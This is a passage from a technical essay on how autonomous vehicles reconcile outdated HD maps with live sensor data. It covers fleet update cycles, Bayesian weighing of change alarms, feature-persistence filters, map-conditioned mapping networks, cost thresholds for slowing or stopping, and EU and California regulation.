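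where $m_0$ is the old position, $x_j$ is the position measured on drive $j$, and each weight $w$ is larger when the measurement is more precise. On a street that has not changed, this averages out the errors of individual drives. Du and colleagues tested the method on 15 groups of overlapping drives. On straight roads, it scored 45.6 mAP on the second pass and 57.6 on the third, while the best of the methods that do not pool drives in this way scored 39.9.

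The same averaging can slow a correction. Suppose the old position has as much weight as ten new drives, and a crew repaints a lane line 50 centimetres to the left. If the software still matches the new line to the old one, ten more drives will move the map by only 25 centimetres. RTMap reduces this problem by removing elements that it recognises as outdated before it averages, so the risk is greatest for shifts small enough to be mistaken for noise. The method also removes temporary results only gradually, by voting. Du and colleagues hope to train it to distinguish lasting changes from passing obstructions.

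Adding more drives does not always improve a map, because some of the images are blurred or dark. *CleanMAP* (Shaw, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used a vision-language model to score how clearly the lane markings showed in each image, taking account of rain, glare, wear and other traffic, and then merged only the best drives over each stretch. With data from a car in Beijing, merging the top three drives gave an average error of 28 centimetres, below the paper's accuracy limit of 32, while the baseline's error was 37. Such filtering delays updates, because if only one drive in three is good enough to use, the operator has to wait three times as long for the same number.

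To confirm a change, Baidu's network compares the new overhead image with the old map and draws an updated map. It then pairs each line it has drawn with at most one line on the old map. Unpaired new lines are recorded as additions and unpaired old lines as deletions. If one line in a pair is solid and the other dashed, the software records a change of style. Using the old map also raised the share of true elements the network found from 75% to 84%, at a fixed precision of 80%. When trained on a larger dataset, the system found about 92% of the changed elements in six test cities, though it raised some false alarms.

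Ning and colleagues describe software that AutoNavi uses for three mapping jobs: connecting the roads inside a junction, finding where lanes merge or split, and deciding on which side of a line a car may drive. People used to check all the results, but now check between 3% and 7%, depending on the task. Ning and colleagues estimate that checking a year's updates by hand would cost 41 million yuan, and that the remaining checks cost 1.94 million. This weakens the argument that a detailed map must be too expensive to maintain. But the saving covers only the manual work for these three jobs, not the vehicles that collect the data or the software that draws the initial lines.

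Staff at AutoNavi still inspect about 200 random outputs for each job every week. Over two months, 98.36% of the junctions in these samples were correct. The company's map contains 2.31 million junctions. If the company revised a tenth of them in a year at that accuracy, nearly 4,000 would have at least one wrong connection. A rule that the map always prevails would pass those errors on to the cars.

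Some layers of a map are harder to update than others. A lane line is a short list of coordinates, but many HD maps also contain a dense three-dimensional cloud of laser points. Lin, Chin and colleagues (2025) note in *SceneEdited* that research on updating has concentrated on lanes, crossings and signals and largely neglected the point cloud. They removed objects from stored scenes and used three recent image-based models to rebuild them from current photographs. The typical error was about 11 metres. So a system may detect that something has appeared beside the road and still be unable to add it to the map.

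### How long a correction takes

Companies publish very little about the full delay between a change on the street and a correction in the car, but they do publish how often they produce updates. Baidu's system has been in use since April 2024 and covers more than 360 cities. Xia and colleagues report that it shortened the update cycle from quarterly to weekly. AutoNavi went from weekly to hourly updates. Waymo (2020) says that a car which detects a change shares it with the operations centre and the rest of the fleet in real time, and that its mapping team checks some changes first, but gives no figure for how long that takes. Du and colleagues don't give one for RTMap either.

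Even so, the change rates can be used to estimate roughly how much a shorter update cycle would help. The figures here are again for the 10 km route in Pittsburgh, and they assume that changes occur at a steady rate and that each update includes every change up to that moment. Moving from quarterly to weekly updates reduces the chance that the route contains at least one unmapped change just before an update from about 74% to 10%. With hourly updates, the chance is less than 0.1%.

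The assumption that every update is complete is generous, because an update can include only what a vehicle has already found. The full delay is the time until enough vehicles have passed, plus processing and checking, plus the time until the car downloads the result. AutoNavi's hourly figure describes the second part. For the first part, suppose the operator requires three drives before it accepts a change. On a main road that a fleet car uses every ten minutes, collecting them takes about half an hour. On a street that gets one visit every two days, it takes nearly a week. At five visits in five months, the minimum in Lambert and Hays's sample, it takes three months, and faster processing would make almost no difference.

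A fleet's map is therefore most current where its cars drive most, which helps the average passenger more than someone going to a quiet street. An operator can compensate by sending cars out specifically to map, as Waymo did during the Covid-19 pandemic on streets that cities had converted into shared spaces. The survey by Wijaya and colleagues describes research on paying drivers to collect data, at rates that depend on where they go, and on roadside cameras and laser scanners, which can collect data without a car being there.

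Map services can also shorten the delay by getting information from road agencies, which know about most planned works before they begin. In the United States, many agencies publish this information in a feed that companies' software can read, using a common format called the Work Zone Data Exchange. An entry can give the stretch of road, the planned start and end, the lanes that will close, and whether anyone has confirmed that the work has begun. A map service can then show a closure before any vehicle encounters it.

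Such a feed describes a plan, so it can refresh every minute and still be wrong if rain keeps the crew at home and nobody tells the agency. The confirmation field addresses this problem if someone at the site fills it in. Cars can also send information to agencies. Waymo's *Partnering with Waze to help cities patch their potholes* (2026) announces a pilot in which the company reports potholes its cars detect to cities and state transport departments. The city or state may then resolve a mismatch by repairing the street instead of having the map changed.

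### Changes too brief to map

No update process can help with a change that ends before the update arrives, and a late update can make matters worse. Suppose a lane closes for a time $D$, and the operator needs a time $L$ to put the closure on the map and the same time to take it off again. If $D$ is longer than $L$, the map is wrong twice: for a time $L$ after the lane closes, when it still shows the lane as open, and for another $L$ after the lane reopens. That makes $2L$ in all. Had the operator ignored the closure, the map would have been wrong for a time $D$. Adding it is therefore an improvement only if

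$$D > 2L$$

If map updates are delayed by a week, the operator should leave out any closure shorter than two weeks, but if the delay is only an hour, it can usefully include any closure longer than two hours. Adding a closure shorter than the delay itself doubles the time for which the map is wrong, because the map omits the closure while the lane is shut and then shows it after the lane has reopened.

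This treats the two errors as equally bad. If an hour of wrongly showing a lane as open (a missed hazard) does $k$ times as much harm as an hour of wrongly showing it as closed (a false hazard), the threshold becomes $(1+1/k)L$. It falls towards $L$ as $k$ grows but never below it, because an entry that arrives after the closure has ended protects nobody.

If the end time is known, the entry can expire automatically when the crew leaves. The second error then disappears, and the closure is worth adding whenever $D$ is greater than $L$. If the start time is also known in advance, the map can show even a one-hour closure for exactly that hour. A work-zone feed is therefore more useful for short closures than a fleet that reports them faster, as long as the work keeps to its timetable.

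That still leaves unscheduled events, such as a tree falling, a lorry breaking down, a police officer waving traffic onto the wrong side of the road, or water collecting under a bridge. Some of these last only minutes, and others last for hours but are most dangerous at the beginning. Some planned works also move, such as a crew repainting lines along a road, and would need a new entry every few minutes.

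Even if map updates are instant, the first vehicle to reach an unannounced change has an outdated map. On a quiet street, the second and third may too, if the operator waits for confirmation before updating. How much this matters depends partly on the vehicle. *Navigating Construction*, by the self-driving truck company Kodiak, argues that an outdated map is tolerable for a robotaxi, because staff can rescue a stuck car and send later ones another way. A truck on a highway has to be able to get through a construction zone safely. When Kodiak's trucks detect a new one, they follow the lane markings instead of the map, then update the map and share it with the fleet.

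## The case for weighing map and sensors by their reliability

On the third view, the car should estimate how likely each source is to be wrong at this place and time, and rely more on the one less likely to be wrong. A camera measures a crossing far better from 15 metres in sunshine than from 60 metres in rain, and yesterday's map is more reliable than last winter's. The designer knows this, but a rule that always favours one source makes no use of it. Always trusting the map and always trusting the cameras are the two extreme settings of a weighting scheme. If the estimates are accurate, weighing the sources will do at least as well on average as either fixed rule, but accurate estimates are hard to get.

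### How much one alarm should count

Suppose a car has a detector that compares the camera images with the map and raises an alarm when they seem not to match. Its *hit rate* $h$ is the chance of an alarm at a place that has changed, and its *false-alarm rate* $f$ is the chance of an alarm at a place that hasn't. Let $C$ mean that the place has changed since the survey, and $A$ that the detector has raised an alarm. Bayes' rule gives

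$$P(C\mid A)=\frac{h\,P(C)}{P(A)},\qquad P(\text{not }C\mid A)=\frac{f\,P(\text{not }C)}{P(A)}$$

Dividing the first equation by the second removes $P(A)$. What remains is a rule about *odds*, meaning the probability that the place has changed divided by the probability that it hasn't:

$$\text{odds after an alarm}=\text{odds before it}\times\frac{h}{f}$$

The odds before the alarm, or *prior odds*, depend on the age of the map. If places change at a constant rate $\lambda$, the chance that a place is still unchanged after a time $t$ is $e^{-\lambda t}$. The prior odds of change are therefore

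$$\frac{1-e^{-\lambda t}}{e^{-\lambda t}}=e^{\lambda t}-1\approx\lambda t$$

The approximation holds while $\lambda t$ is small, so at first the odds grow in proportion to the map's age. In Pittsburgh, where 0.68% of tiles changed in five months, the chance that a given tile has changed is about 0.0045% one day after the survey and 1.6% after a year.

A good detector might have a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, to use invented figures. Each alarm would then multiply the odds of a change by 95. The table starts from two priors: the rate of 5.5 changed tiles in 100,000 that Lambert and Hays found for a fleet in service, and the rate for a Pittsburgh map that nobody has updated for five months.

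| Independent alarms | Fleet in service | Five-month-old map of Pittsburgh |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0055% | 0.68% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 39% |
| 2 | 33% | 98% |
| 3 | 98% | over 99.9% |

Even with a detector this good, the chance that a tile has changed after one alarm is only 0.5%, because changes are so rare. In a million tiles, only 55 have changed, and the detector flags 52 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,945, which makes about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 190 is real. A car that redrew its map after every alarm would nearly always replace a correct entry with a wrong one, while a car that ignored even the third alarm would be wrong 98% of the time. A single alarm is much more likely to be real in the right-hand column, where the map is old, and no fixed rule can account for that difference.

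The absence of a detection is also evidence, and it multiplies the odds of change by $(1-h)/(1-f)$, or about one twentieth in this example. One pass without a detection over the old Pittsburgh map reduces the chance that a tile has changed from 0.68% to about 0.03%, so driving a street regularly can keep confidence in an old map high without a new survey.

### Why thirty video frames are not thirty alarms

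Multiplying by 95 each time is correct only if the alarms are independent, meaning that one false alarm doesn't make the next more likely. Successive video frames are far from independent. If a parked truck makes a crossing look as if it has gone in one frame, it will probably do so in the next.

For the second alarm, the right ratio is how often a true alarm repeats divided by how often a false one does. Suppose a true alarm repeats in the next frame 99% of the time and a false one 90% of the time. The second frame then multiplies the odds of change by only 1.1, raising the probability from 0.52% to 0.57%. Software that treated the frames as independent would raise the probability to 98% after three frames, which take less than a third of a second at ten frames a second.

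Alarms from different days are much better evidence, since the truck will probably have moved. They still aren't fully independent, because the network may mistake the same strip of fresh tar for a lane line every day, and so may every other car running the same software. An operator can deal with this by measuring how often false alarms recur at the same place, using past cases that people have checked. Confirmation from a different kind of sensor, such as lidar, is also stronger evidence than another camera image.

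### Giving each feature a lifespan

A single rate of change for a whole tile doesn't distinguish a kerb, which may last for decades, from a traffic cone, which may last for a day. *Towards Lifelong Feature-Based Mapping in Semi-Static Environments* (Rosen, Mason and Leonard, 2016) applies the same reasoning to each feature separately. Its *persistence filter* models each feature as existing from the moment a robot first detects it until an unknown time $T$, when it disappears. The designer supplies a survival function $S(t)$, the probability that the feature lasts beyond time $t$, along with the rates at which the detector misses features that are present and reports features that are gone.

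After readings $y_1,\dots,y_N$, the last of them at time $t_N$, the probability that the feature is still present at any later time $t$ is

$$P(T\ge t\mid y_{1:N})=\frac{P(y_{1:N}\mid T\ge t_N)}{P(y_{1:N})}\,S(t)$$

The numerator is the probability of getting these readings if the feature was there throughout. The denominator is their overall probability, which the software finds by summing over every possibility, such as the feature vanishing before the first reading or between the first and second. It can update both quantities with a fixed amount of work per reading, however long the history. The fraction changes only when a new reading arrives, so between readings the belief declines only because of $S(t)$.

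The simplest choice for $S(t)$ is $e^{-\lambda t}$, which gives the feature a half-life of $\ln 2/\lambda$. Suppose cones have a half-life of one day and kerbs one of 40 years, and that the detector has false-positive and false-negative rates of 10%. A car records a cone and a kerb, returns a day later, and detects neither. The filter now gives the cone a 10% chance of still being there and the kerb more than 99.9%. After another day with no new observations, the cone's chance falls to 5%, while the kerb's hardly changes. This comes close to the division of labour that Lambert and Hays propose, but it follows from the half-lives and doesn't require sorting features into two classes.

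The half-life is often unknown. Rosen and colleagues suggest learning one for each class of object, or spreading the probability over a wide range of disappearance rates when the designer knows almost nothing. With the second approach, a feature that has lasted a long time becomes less likely to disappear soon, because it is probably durable.

In simulations, they compared the filter with a program that always accepted its latest reading, which applies the rule of letting perception prevail to one feature at a time. With error rates of 10%, the filter was clearly better at deciding when to delete a feature from the map. The simple program did better on one measure, the average gap between belief and truth, when the detector was very accurate and visits were rare. In those conditions the filter loses confidence in features that are still there. So trusting the latest reading is a decent approximation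 if the sensors hardly ever fail, which is what advocates of mapless driving hope for.

Later researchers have mostly worked on the filter's assumptions. Nobre, Heckman and colleagues, in *online probabilistic change detection feature based maps*, drop the assumption that features disappear independently, because neighbouring features often disappear together. If a crew has removed one line of a crossing, the others have probably gone too. Two systems from 2026 try to estimate lifespans better. *PreSIST* has a vision-language model predict how long each object is likely to stay where it is, which is useful for objects the robot has only just encountered. *Which Objects Stay?* takes its starting estimate from the recorded histories of similar-looking objects, without a language model, and then adjusts the estimate for each object as observations come in.

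### Changes that come back

Once the persistence filter has decided that a feature is gone, it has no way of expecting the feature to return. That is a poor model of a street that closes every night. The opposite approach is to model the rhythm. Krajník, Fentanes and colleagues (2017), in *FreMEn* (short for Frequency Map Enhancement), replace the fixed probability that a map entry is true with a probability that varies over time as a sum of waves:

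$$p(t)=p_0+\sum_{k}a_k\cos\left(\frac{2\pi t}{\tau_k}+\varphi_k\right)$$

Here $p_0$ is the long-run average, and each wave has a strength $a_k$, a timing $\varphi_k$ and a period $\tau_k$, such as a day or a week. The software finds the strongest waves by frequency analysis of past observations. It needs to store only a few numbers for each map entry.

A street that closes from 22:00 to 5:00 is open 71% of the time, but a map entry of "71% open" is misleading at every hour. If the map instead models the chance that the street is open as a single daily wave, the estimate falls to about 20% at 1:30 and reaches 100% (after capping) in the early afternoon. Adding shorter waves makes the changes at 22:00 and 5:00 sharper. A car planning a trip for tonight can use the estimate before any sensor is near the street. Krajník, Pulido Fentanes and colleagues tested robots with such maps over periods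 from weeks to years and found that predicting the state of the surroundings made the robots more efficient.

The method depends on the rhythm continuing. If the authorities change the closing time, the waves will still follow the old timetable. Saavedra-Ruiz, Nashed and colleagues (2025) point out in *Perpetua* that FreMEn learns from a batch of past data and can't adjust to new observations as they arrive. Their system pairs each persistence filter with an *emergence filter*, which estimates how long an absent feature will take to reappear, and switches between the two. It can also model several lifespans for one feature, as when a parking space is sometimes occupied for an hour and sometimes for a day.

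The comparison of the persistence filter, FreMEn and Perpetua used images of a university car park in Brazil, taken every five minutes for more than 30 days. A standard object detector, right about 85% of the time, supplied the observations for 28 spaces. Scores are balanced accuracy, which averages a method's accuracy on occupied moments and its accuracy on empty ones, so guessing scores 50%. The best scores were 51% for the persistence filter, 59% for FreMEn and 82% for Perpetua. But a variant of the persistence filter that gives extra weight to the latest observation also reached 81%, so most of Perpetua's advantage here may come from being able to register that a car has returned. In a second view with 45 spaces, FreMEn beat all the filters at predicting more than about ten hours ahead. That makes sense, because the latest observation is little help in predicting the next day, whereas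 the daily pattern still applies.

*Predictive Spatio-Temporal Scene Graphs for Semi-Static Scenes* (2026) describes a successor to Perpetua that combines both predictions and gives past observations less weight the longer it goes without new ones. After a long enough gap, the estimate depends only on the designers' prior assumptions. This is a sensible way to treat an old map if those assumptions were reasonable.

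### Networks that take an old map as input

Filters of this kind can establish that a lane line has gone, but not where the new one is. *Prior-informed mapping* does both at once with a neural network that takes the camera images and an old map and outputs a new map of the surroundings. The network learns from examples how much weight to give each source, so the designer doesn't have to specify it.

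MapEX, the system Sun, Yang and colleagues present in *Mind the map!* (2023), builds on the MapTR family of online mapping models and fills some of their query slots in advance with lines from the old map. It places 20 evenly spaced points along each old line and makes a query for each point. The first two numbers in the query are the point's coordinates, the next three mark the line's type (divider, crossing or boundary), and the rest are zeros. The other slots stay free for elements missing from the old map. The network then compares every slot with the bird's-eye features from the cameras. It can keep an old line, move it, or discard it by labelling the slot as background.

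Sun and colleagues had no outdated maps paired with correct new ones, so they damaged correct nuScenes maps in several ways. In one scenario, they kept only the road boundaries. In two others, they added random errors to the positions of whole elements (standard deviation 1 metre) or of individual points (5 metres). For the outdated scenario, they removed half of the crossings and lane dividers, added some false crossings and slightly warped the rest. The final scenario mixed these outdated maps with correct ones. The table gives the mAP scores. The "map only" network had no camera images but could make learned corrections to the map.

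| Old map | Map only | Cameras only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road boundaries only | 54.7 | 61.4 | 76.2 |
| Elements shifted | 69.5 | 61.4 | 84.8 |
| Points scattered | 43.5 | 61.4 | 70.9 |
| Outdated | 73.3 | 61.4 | 85.9 |
| Outdated half the time | 85.9 | 61.4 | 93.1 |

Using both sources beat using either alone in every row. The score of 84.8 with shifted elements was also well above the 78.5 of the best camera-only model at the time, which used a much larger image network. The third row is perhaps the best argument for weighing the sources, because the scattered map added more than nine points despite being far worse than the cameras. A rule of trusting only the better source would have discarded that map.

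The network did not always learn to use the map by itself. MapTR's method of matching predicted lines to true ones does not tie the slot containing the old kerb to the true kerb, so the network can use a free slot to find the kerb in the images and leave the map's slot unused. In the boundaries-only scenario, where the old boundaries were exactly right, two out of three training runs scored below 80 on boundaries, though copying them would have scored nearly 100.

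The remedy was to fix some of the matches in advance. If an old line lies within an average of 1 metre of the true line it came from, the training software pairs the two, so the network gets credit for using that slot. This raised the boundary score to 99.9. Without the 1-metre limit, the network was forced to use lines that were too far off, and its score with shifted elements fell from 84.8 to 82.6. With shifted elements, the network scored about the same without fixed matches (84.7), and in the outdated scenario they mainly made the training runs more consistent.

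### What the scores leave out

Much of MapEX's gain comes from returning correct lines that it was given. When its map contained only road boundaries, its score for boundaries rose by 37.5 points, but its scores for dividers and crossings, which were not in the map, rose by only 3.7 and 2.8. *M3TR* (Immel, Fehler and colleagues, 2024) therefore counts only the elements missing from the old map, and it uses Argoverse 2 to test on streets away from the training streets. In those tests, a rebuilt MapEX that was given the road boundaries averaged 47.2 on the other four types of element, compared with 45.7 for the same model without a map. The paper's own model reached about 50. An old map therefore does help a network find what has been added, but only by a few points.

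MapEX needs a separately trained network for each kind of map damage, but a car doesn't know in advance what is wrong with its map. For M3TR, Immel and colleagues instead trained one general model on nine kinds of partial map. On Argoverse 2 it averaged 52.1, close to the 52.6 averaged by a set of specialised models, and it was slightly better than the ordinary model even with no map. On the smaller nuScenes dataset it fell further behind the specialised models, scoring 24.3 against 27.2.

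The second difference is that M3TR removes outdated elements before the network receives the map, and has the network fill the gaps. Immel and colleagues argue that this is more realistic than random noise, because real changes affect related elements together, as when a city turns part of a road into a cycle lane, and leave the rest alone. The drawback is that another system must first identify the outdated elements. A persistence filter or a change detector could do this, but M3TR's scores assume perfect identification.

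*Driving with Prior Maps* (Zeng, Chang and colleagues, 2024) raises another objection to artificial old maps. MapEX makes its maps by damaging the correct answers, so they may reveal part of the solution in a way that a real old map would not. The objection is fair, but it also applies to one of the inputs to the paper's own system, PriorDrive, which is a correct map with its crossings and dividers removed. The other two inputs avoid the problem. An ordinary OpenStreetMap street map raised MapTRv2's score on nuScenes from 61.5 to 64.5, and maps that the model itself had drawn on other passes through the same place raised it to 65.7. These gains are much smaller than MapEX's, and probably a better guide to what an imperfect map contributes. Adding the map as extra queries also worked better than using it to replace the model's own queries, which fits the view that neither source should displace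 the other.

### Too much trust in a good map

A network that always has a good map in training can come to depend on it. In *Uni-PrevPredMap*, Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained one version of their model with a map in every example. It scored 82.9 on nuScenes with a map and 16.6 without one, while a network trained without maps would have scored over 60. The cameras worked normally in both tests, but the network had never needed to learn to use them on their own.

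Their solution was to vary the training. In half of the examples the model gets only the current images, in 30% it also gets its own recent predictions, and in 20% it gets both the predictions and a map. About half of the lines on that map are misplaced by up to 6 metres. The model scored 80.9 with a map of this kind and 74.0 without one. The varied training lowered the score with a map by two points and raised the score without one by 57.

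Peng and colleagues then tried errors that the model had not encountered in training:

| Map given to the model | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct | 85.6 |
| Up to ten false elements added | 85.2 |
| Up to ten true elements removed | 82.5 |
| Whole map rotated by up to 15 degrees | 77.0 |
| Whole map shifted by up to 9 metres | 74.6 |
| None | 74.0 |

Even the worst of these maps did no harm on average. In a harsher test, the researchers mirrored the map, making the road layout plausible but wrong almost everywhere. In the examples they show, the model drew the real road and behaved much as if it had no map. They describe the mirrored map as a stand-in for a real outdated one, since no public dataset pairs outdated maps with sensor data from before and after natural changes. Artificial damage may be a poor guide to how these models cope with real changes.

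The top row also shows a drawback of caution. The map was perfect, yet the model scored only 85.6, so it must have rejected or distorted some correct lines. One possible reason, based on Bayes' rule, is that a network learns its prior odds from its training examples, and in these, about half of the lines on the map were wrong. The fleet figures imply that on real streets, a place differs from a well-kept map only a few times in 100,000. A network trained on such damaged maps is therefore likely to rely far too little on a good one. Training at the true rate wouldn't work either, because the network would have almost no changes to learn from. A designer could correct for the difference afterwards if the network produced a probability of change for each element, but MapEX and Uni-PrevPredMap only output the finished map.

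Another weakness of the nuScenes scores for MapEX, PriorDrive and Uni-PrevPredMap is that they use the dataset's original split, in which some test streets also appear in the training drives. The "cameras only" scores therefore partly reflect recall of those streets. In an unfamiliar city, camera-only models would do worse, and a map might help more than these scores suggest.

### When the reliability figures are out of date

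The most obvious objection to weighing the sources by reliability is that estimates of how fast streets change, or how often a detector is wrong, are also stored claims about the world and can become outdated too. If a street has stayed the same for 20 years, the system will give its map of that street a lot of weight, and it will still do so the morning after the city rebuilds the street.

The alarm example shows that an error in the prior is the less serious of these mistakes, because the prior enters the calculation only once and a few good observations overwhelm the error. Suppose streets now change ten times as fast as the car assumes. After two alarms, the car estimates a 33% probability of change when the true figure is 83%. After three, it estimates 98% when the true figure is 99.8%.

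An error in the false-alarm rate compounds with every alarm. If snow or a dirty lens raises the rate from 1% to 5%, each alarm should multiply the odds of a change by 19 instead of 95. After three alarms, the probability of a change is then 27%, but a car still using the old rate calculates 98%. So designers should worry more about a detector that performs worse than when they measured it than about an outdated rate of change. The prior matters most for the first car to reach a changed street, because that car has no earlier alarms to use.

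The natural response is to keep re-estimating reliability. Whenever a person confirms or rejects an alarm, the operator learns more about false alarms in those conditions. Misses are harder to count because nobody investigates places where the detector raised no alarm, so the operator also needs random checks like those AutoNavi's staff carry out. But updating quickly has risks too. *Predictive and adaptive maps for long-term visual navigation in changing environments* (2026) describes a robot that revises its map after each trip. If it adapts slowly, the map can't keep up with rapid change, but if it adapts quickly, occasional errors in matching images get into the map and gradually spoil it. The best speed therefore differs between a quiet street and a building site.

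An operator can at least test whether the system's estimates are *calibrated*. If they are, about 80% of the features given an 80% chance of still being there will turn out to be there. *Which Objects Stay?* reports such a test and notes that earlier work on maps of changing objects did not. A good result applies only to the places and seasons in the test data, so the operator needs to repeat the test for new ones.

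### Weights that nobody can read

If a car uses explicit odds to decide what to do and acts wrongly, an investigator can look up the prior, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate and work out which one was at fault. Learned fusion doesn't allow this kind of check. In Uni-PrevPredMap, the balance between map and cameras is spread across the network's filters and attention weights, and Peng and colleagues deliberately set none of it by hand, so no stored number shows how much weight the model gives the map at a particular junction.

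Engineers can still test such a network from the outside by giving it the same images with a correct map, a damaged map and no map, and comparing the results. Peng and colleagues used this method to show that their model resists false map elements better than a shift of the whole map. These tests cover only the kinds of damage that somebody thought to try, so they can't rule out that the network will rely on the wrong source for a particular combination of junction, weather and outdated map.

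Another option is to have the network report its own uncertainty. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *UncAD*, do this for maps that a car builds from its sensors. For each coordinate of a point on the map, the network predicts a position $\mu$ and a margin $b$. If the true position is $p$, the penalty in training is

$$\log(2b)+\frac{|p-\mu|}{b}$$

A very small $b$ makes the second term large whenever the position is wrong, and a very large $b$ makes the first term large even when the position is right. The penalty is lowest when $b$ equals the actual error, so training pushes the network to estimate its error accurately. The planner then avoids paths close to boundaries whose position is uncertain. Added to an existing driving model, the method reduced the collision rate on nuScenes from 0.23% to 0.17% and the share of moments when the planned path left the road from 1.39% to 0.80%. The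 method estimates only the reliability of the sensors, but a planner could use a margin for the stored map in the same way.

Sun and colleagues tried something similar with MapEX. They added an output that indicates whether the old map is fully accurate, and used the old map unchanged whenever this output indicated no error. The score was 93.0 with the extra output and 93.1 without it. They concluded that MapEX doesn't need it, since the network already recognises accurate maps. But the result could also justify including the output, since it gives engineers a readable verdict on the map and lowered the score by only 0.1. That verdict might not match how the network uses the map internally, unless the software acts on the verdict directly, as it did in their test.

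## The case for acting on whichever source reports danger

A car can drive sensibly without knowing whether its map is right. In the alarm example above, the chance that the street had changed was only 0.5% after the first alarm. That is far too low to justify redrawing the map, but it may be enough to justify slowing down for a few seconds.

Evidence alone should determine what the car believes, but its choice of action should also depend on how bad each possible mistake would be. Driving into a hazard is usually much worse than slowing down unnecessarily. On the fourth view, the car should therefore act cautiously if either the map or the sensors indicate danger, even when it calculates that there is probably no danger.

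### How likely the danger has to be

Let $p$ be the probability that a place is dangerous. Let $F$ be the cost of needless caution (a false hazard) and $M$ the cost of a missed hazard, each measured against what the better choice would have cost. Caution is a mistake only if the place is safe, so its expected cost is $(1-p)F$. Carrying on is a mistake only if the place is dangerous, so its expected cost is $pM$. Caution is the cheaper choice when $pM > (1-p)F$, which rearranges to

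$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If missing a hazard is 1,000 times as bad as slowing down needlessly, the threshold for slowing down is a probability of 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. After the first alarm, the probability is five times that. If a needless slowdown counts as 1, the expected harm is 5.2 from carrying on and just under 1 from slowing down, so the car should slow down even though the odds are 190 to 1 that nothing has changed. It should not edit the map yet, because deleting a correct entry is roughly as bad as keeping an outdated one. The threshold for editing is therefore nearer 50%, which the probability passes only at the third alarm.

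This policy often makes the car slow down needlessly. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per 30-metre tile, this happens about every 3 km. At five seconds each, these slowdowns add about 17 seconds to a 10 km trip, which passengers would notice but probably put up with.

The calculation treats every change as dangerous, but many are not. If fewer than about one change in five would endanger a car that kept following its old map, a first alarm no longer justifies slowing down. A detector that can tell a missing lane from a slightly shifted crossing is therefore much more useful than one that only signals a mismatch.

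The ratio of 1,000 is also invented, and the answer depends heavily on it. If a slowdown delays the car by five seconds, the ratio equates a missed hazard with a delay of less than an hour and a half, which is very little for a serious crash. But $M$ has to be an average over all missed hazards, and many of them end in a late swerve or an awkward stop. A designer also can't choose an enormous ratio just to be safe. Above about 18,000, the background rate of 5.5 changed tiles in 100,000 already exceeds the threshold, so the car should slow down everywhere, even with no alarm, and the calculation is really about its normal speed.

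The cautious rule still needs a probability, so it shares some of the problems of weighing the two sources. But a rougher estimate is enough, because all that matters is which side of the threshold the probability falls on. In this example, a detector with a 95% hit rate can have a false-alarm rate of up to about 5% before its first alarm stops justifying a slowdown. If snow pushes the rate higher than that, the alarms carry too little information to act on, and the snow itself is a better reason to slow down.

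### An unmapped obstacle and an unseen stop sign

Suppose the cameras detect something solid in a lane that the map shows as clear. The map is weak evidence that the lane is empty, because a map of lasting features would not show a ladder that fell off a van this morning. Even if nine out of ten such detections are steam or plastic bags, a 10% chance of a real obstacle is a hundred times the threshold. Slowing down also improves the evidence, because distance estimates from the cameras improve as the car gets closer, and a lower speed gives the software more frames before it has to commit to braking or steering.

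The opposite conflict arises when the map shows a stop sign that the cameras don't detect. The city may have removed the sign, or a parked van may be hiding it. Suppose one in 1,000 mapped stop signs is gone and the cameras miss one in 20 of those still standing. Each independent pass without a detection makes the odds that the sign is gone 20 times higher.

| Passes without a detection | Chance that the sign is still there |
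|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 2 | 71% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 4 | 0.6% |
| 5 | 0.03% |

After the third pass, the operator should believe the sign is gone. But if running a real stop sign is 1,000 times as bad as stopping for nothing, the car should still stop on the fourth pass and can drive through only on the fifth. This holds only if the passes are independent. If a branch may have grown over the sign, someone should go and look before the operator removes the sign from the map.

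In the first conflict the car acts on its cameras, and in the second on its map, so the rule favours neither source. The rule assumes that one available action is clearly cautious. If the cameras detect an obstacle ahead and the map shows a tram track where the car would swerve, both choices carry a risk and the car has to compare the risks. The rule also doesn't help when both sources indicate that a dangerous place is safe, as can happen with a flooded road.

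### From slowing down to stopping

A car has several fallbacks between carrying on and stopping. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, which sets the EU's approval rules for driverless vehicles, defines a "control strategy" that may include a lower top speed, collision avoidance, help from a remote operator and a controlled stop.

Slowing down delays the car by seconds and helps with almost any hazard. Widening the margins, by moving over within the lane or leaving a longer gap, causes even less delay, but it helps only if the danger is beside the car's path or in the vehicle ahead. Rerouting can avoid the hazard altogether if the car learns of it before the last suitable junction. But the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), which explains the department's proposed rules, notes that a detour off the freeway may take a heavy truck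 outside the conditions its maker designed it for, so the truck may have to stop instead.

A car can also request confirmation from a person. Under the EU regulation, a remote operator may confirm a manoeuvre that the system proposes while the car is stationary, but may not drive the car. The car therefore has to stop first, and the length of the stop depends on how quickly the operator answers.

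The last resort is a *minimal risk manoeuvre*, in which the car stops itself. Under the regulation, it must stop in the safest possible place given the traffic and the road, and brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared unless there is a severe failure. Stopping from 50 km/h at that rate takes about 24 metres. The car may move off again only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause is gone.

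Each step has its own threshold. The losses below are again invented, and one needless slowdown counts as one unit. In this example, slowing down prevents only part of the harm.

| Action | Cost if the place is safe | Cost if it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 1,000 |
| Slow down | 1 | 300 |
| Stop in the lane | 50 | 0 |

Slowing down has the lowest expected loss when the probability of danger is between 0.14% and 14%, and stopping does above that. If every change were dangerous, one alarm would put the probability at 0.5% and the car would slow down; a second independent alarm would raise it to 33% and the car would stop. If the car couldn't slow down, it would have to stop whenever the probability exceeded 4.8%, so a good intermediate fallback prevents many needless stops.

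Doctors face a similar choice. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, order a test between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one. Slowing down serves as both a mild treatment and a test, so it suits a wide range of probabilities of danger.

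### What the regulations require

The performance requirements in the 2022 European regulation do not rank the map and the sensors, so manufacturers decide how to resolve a conflict between them. The requirements do oblige the car to detect and respond to road works, signs, markings and debris, and to obey traffic rules, with no exception for an outdated map. A car that fails to stop at a new stop sign because its map lacks one has therefore broken the rules.

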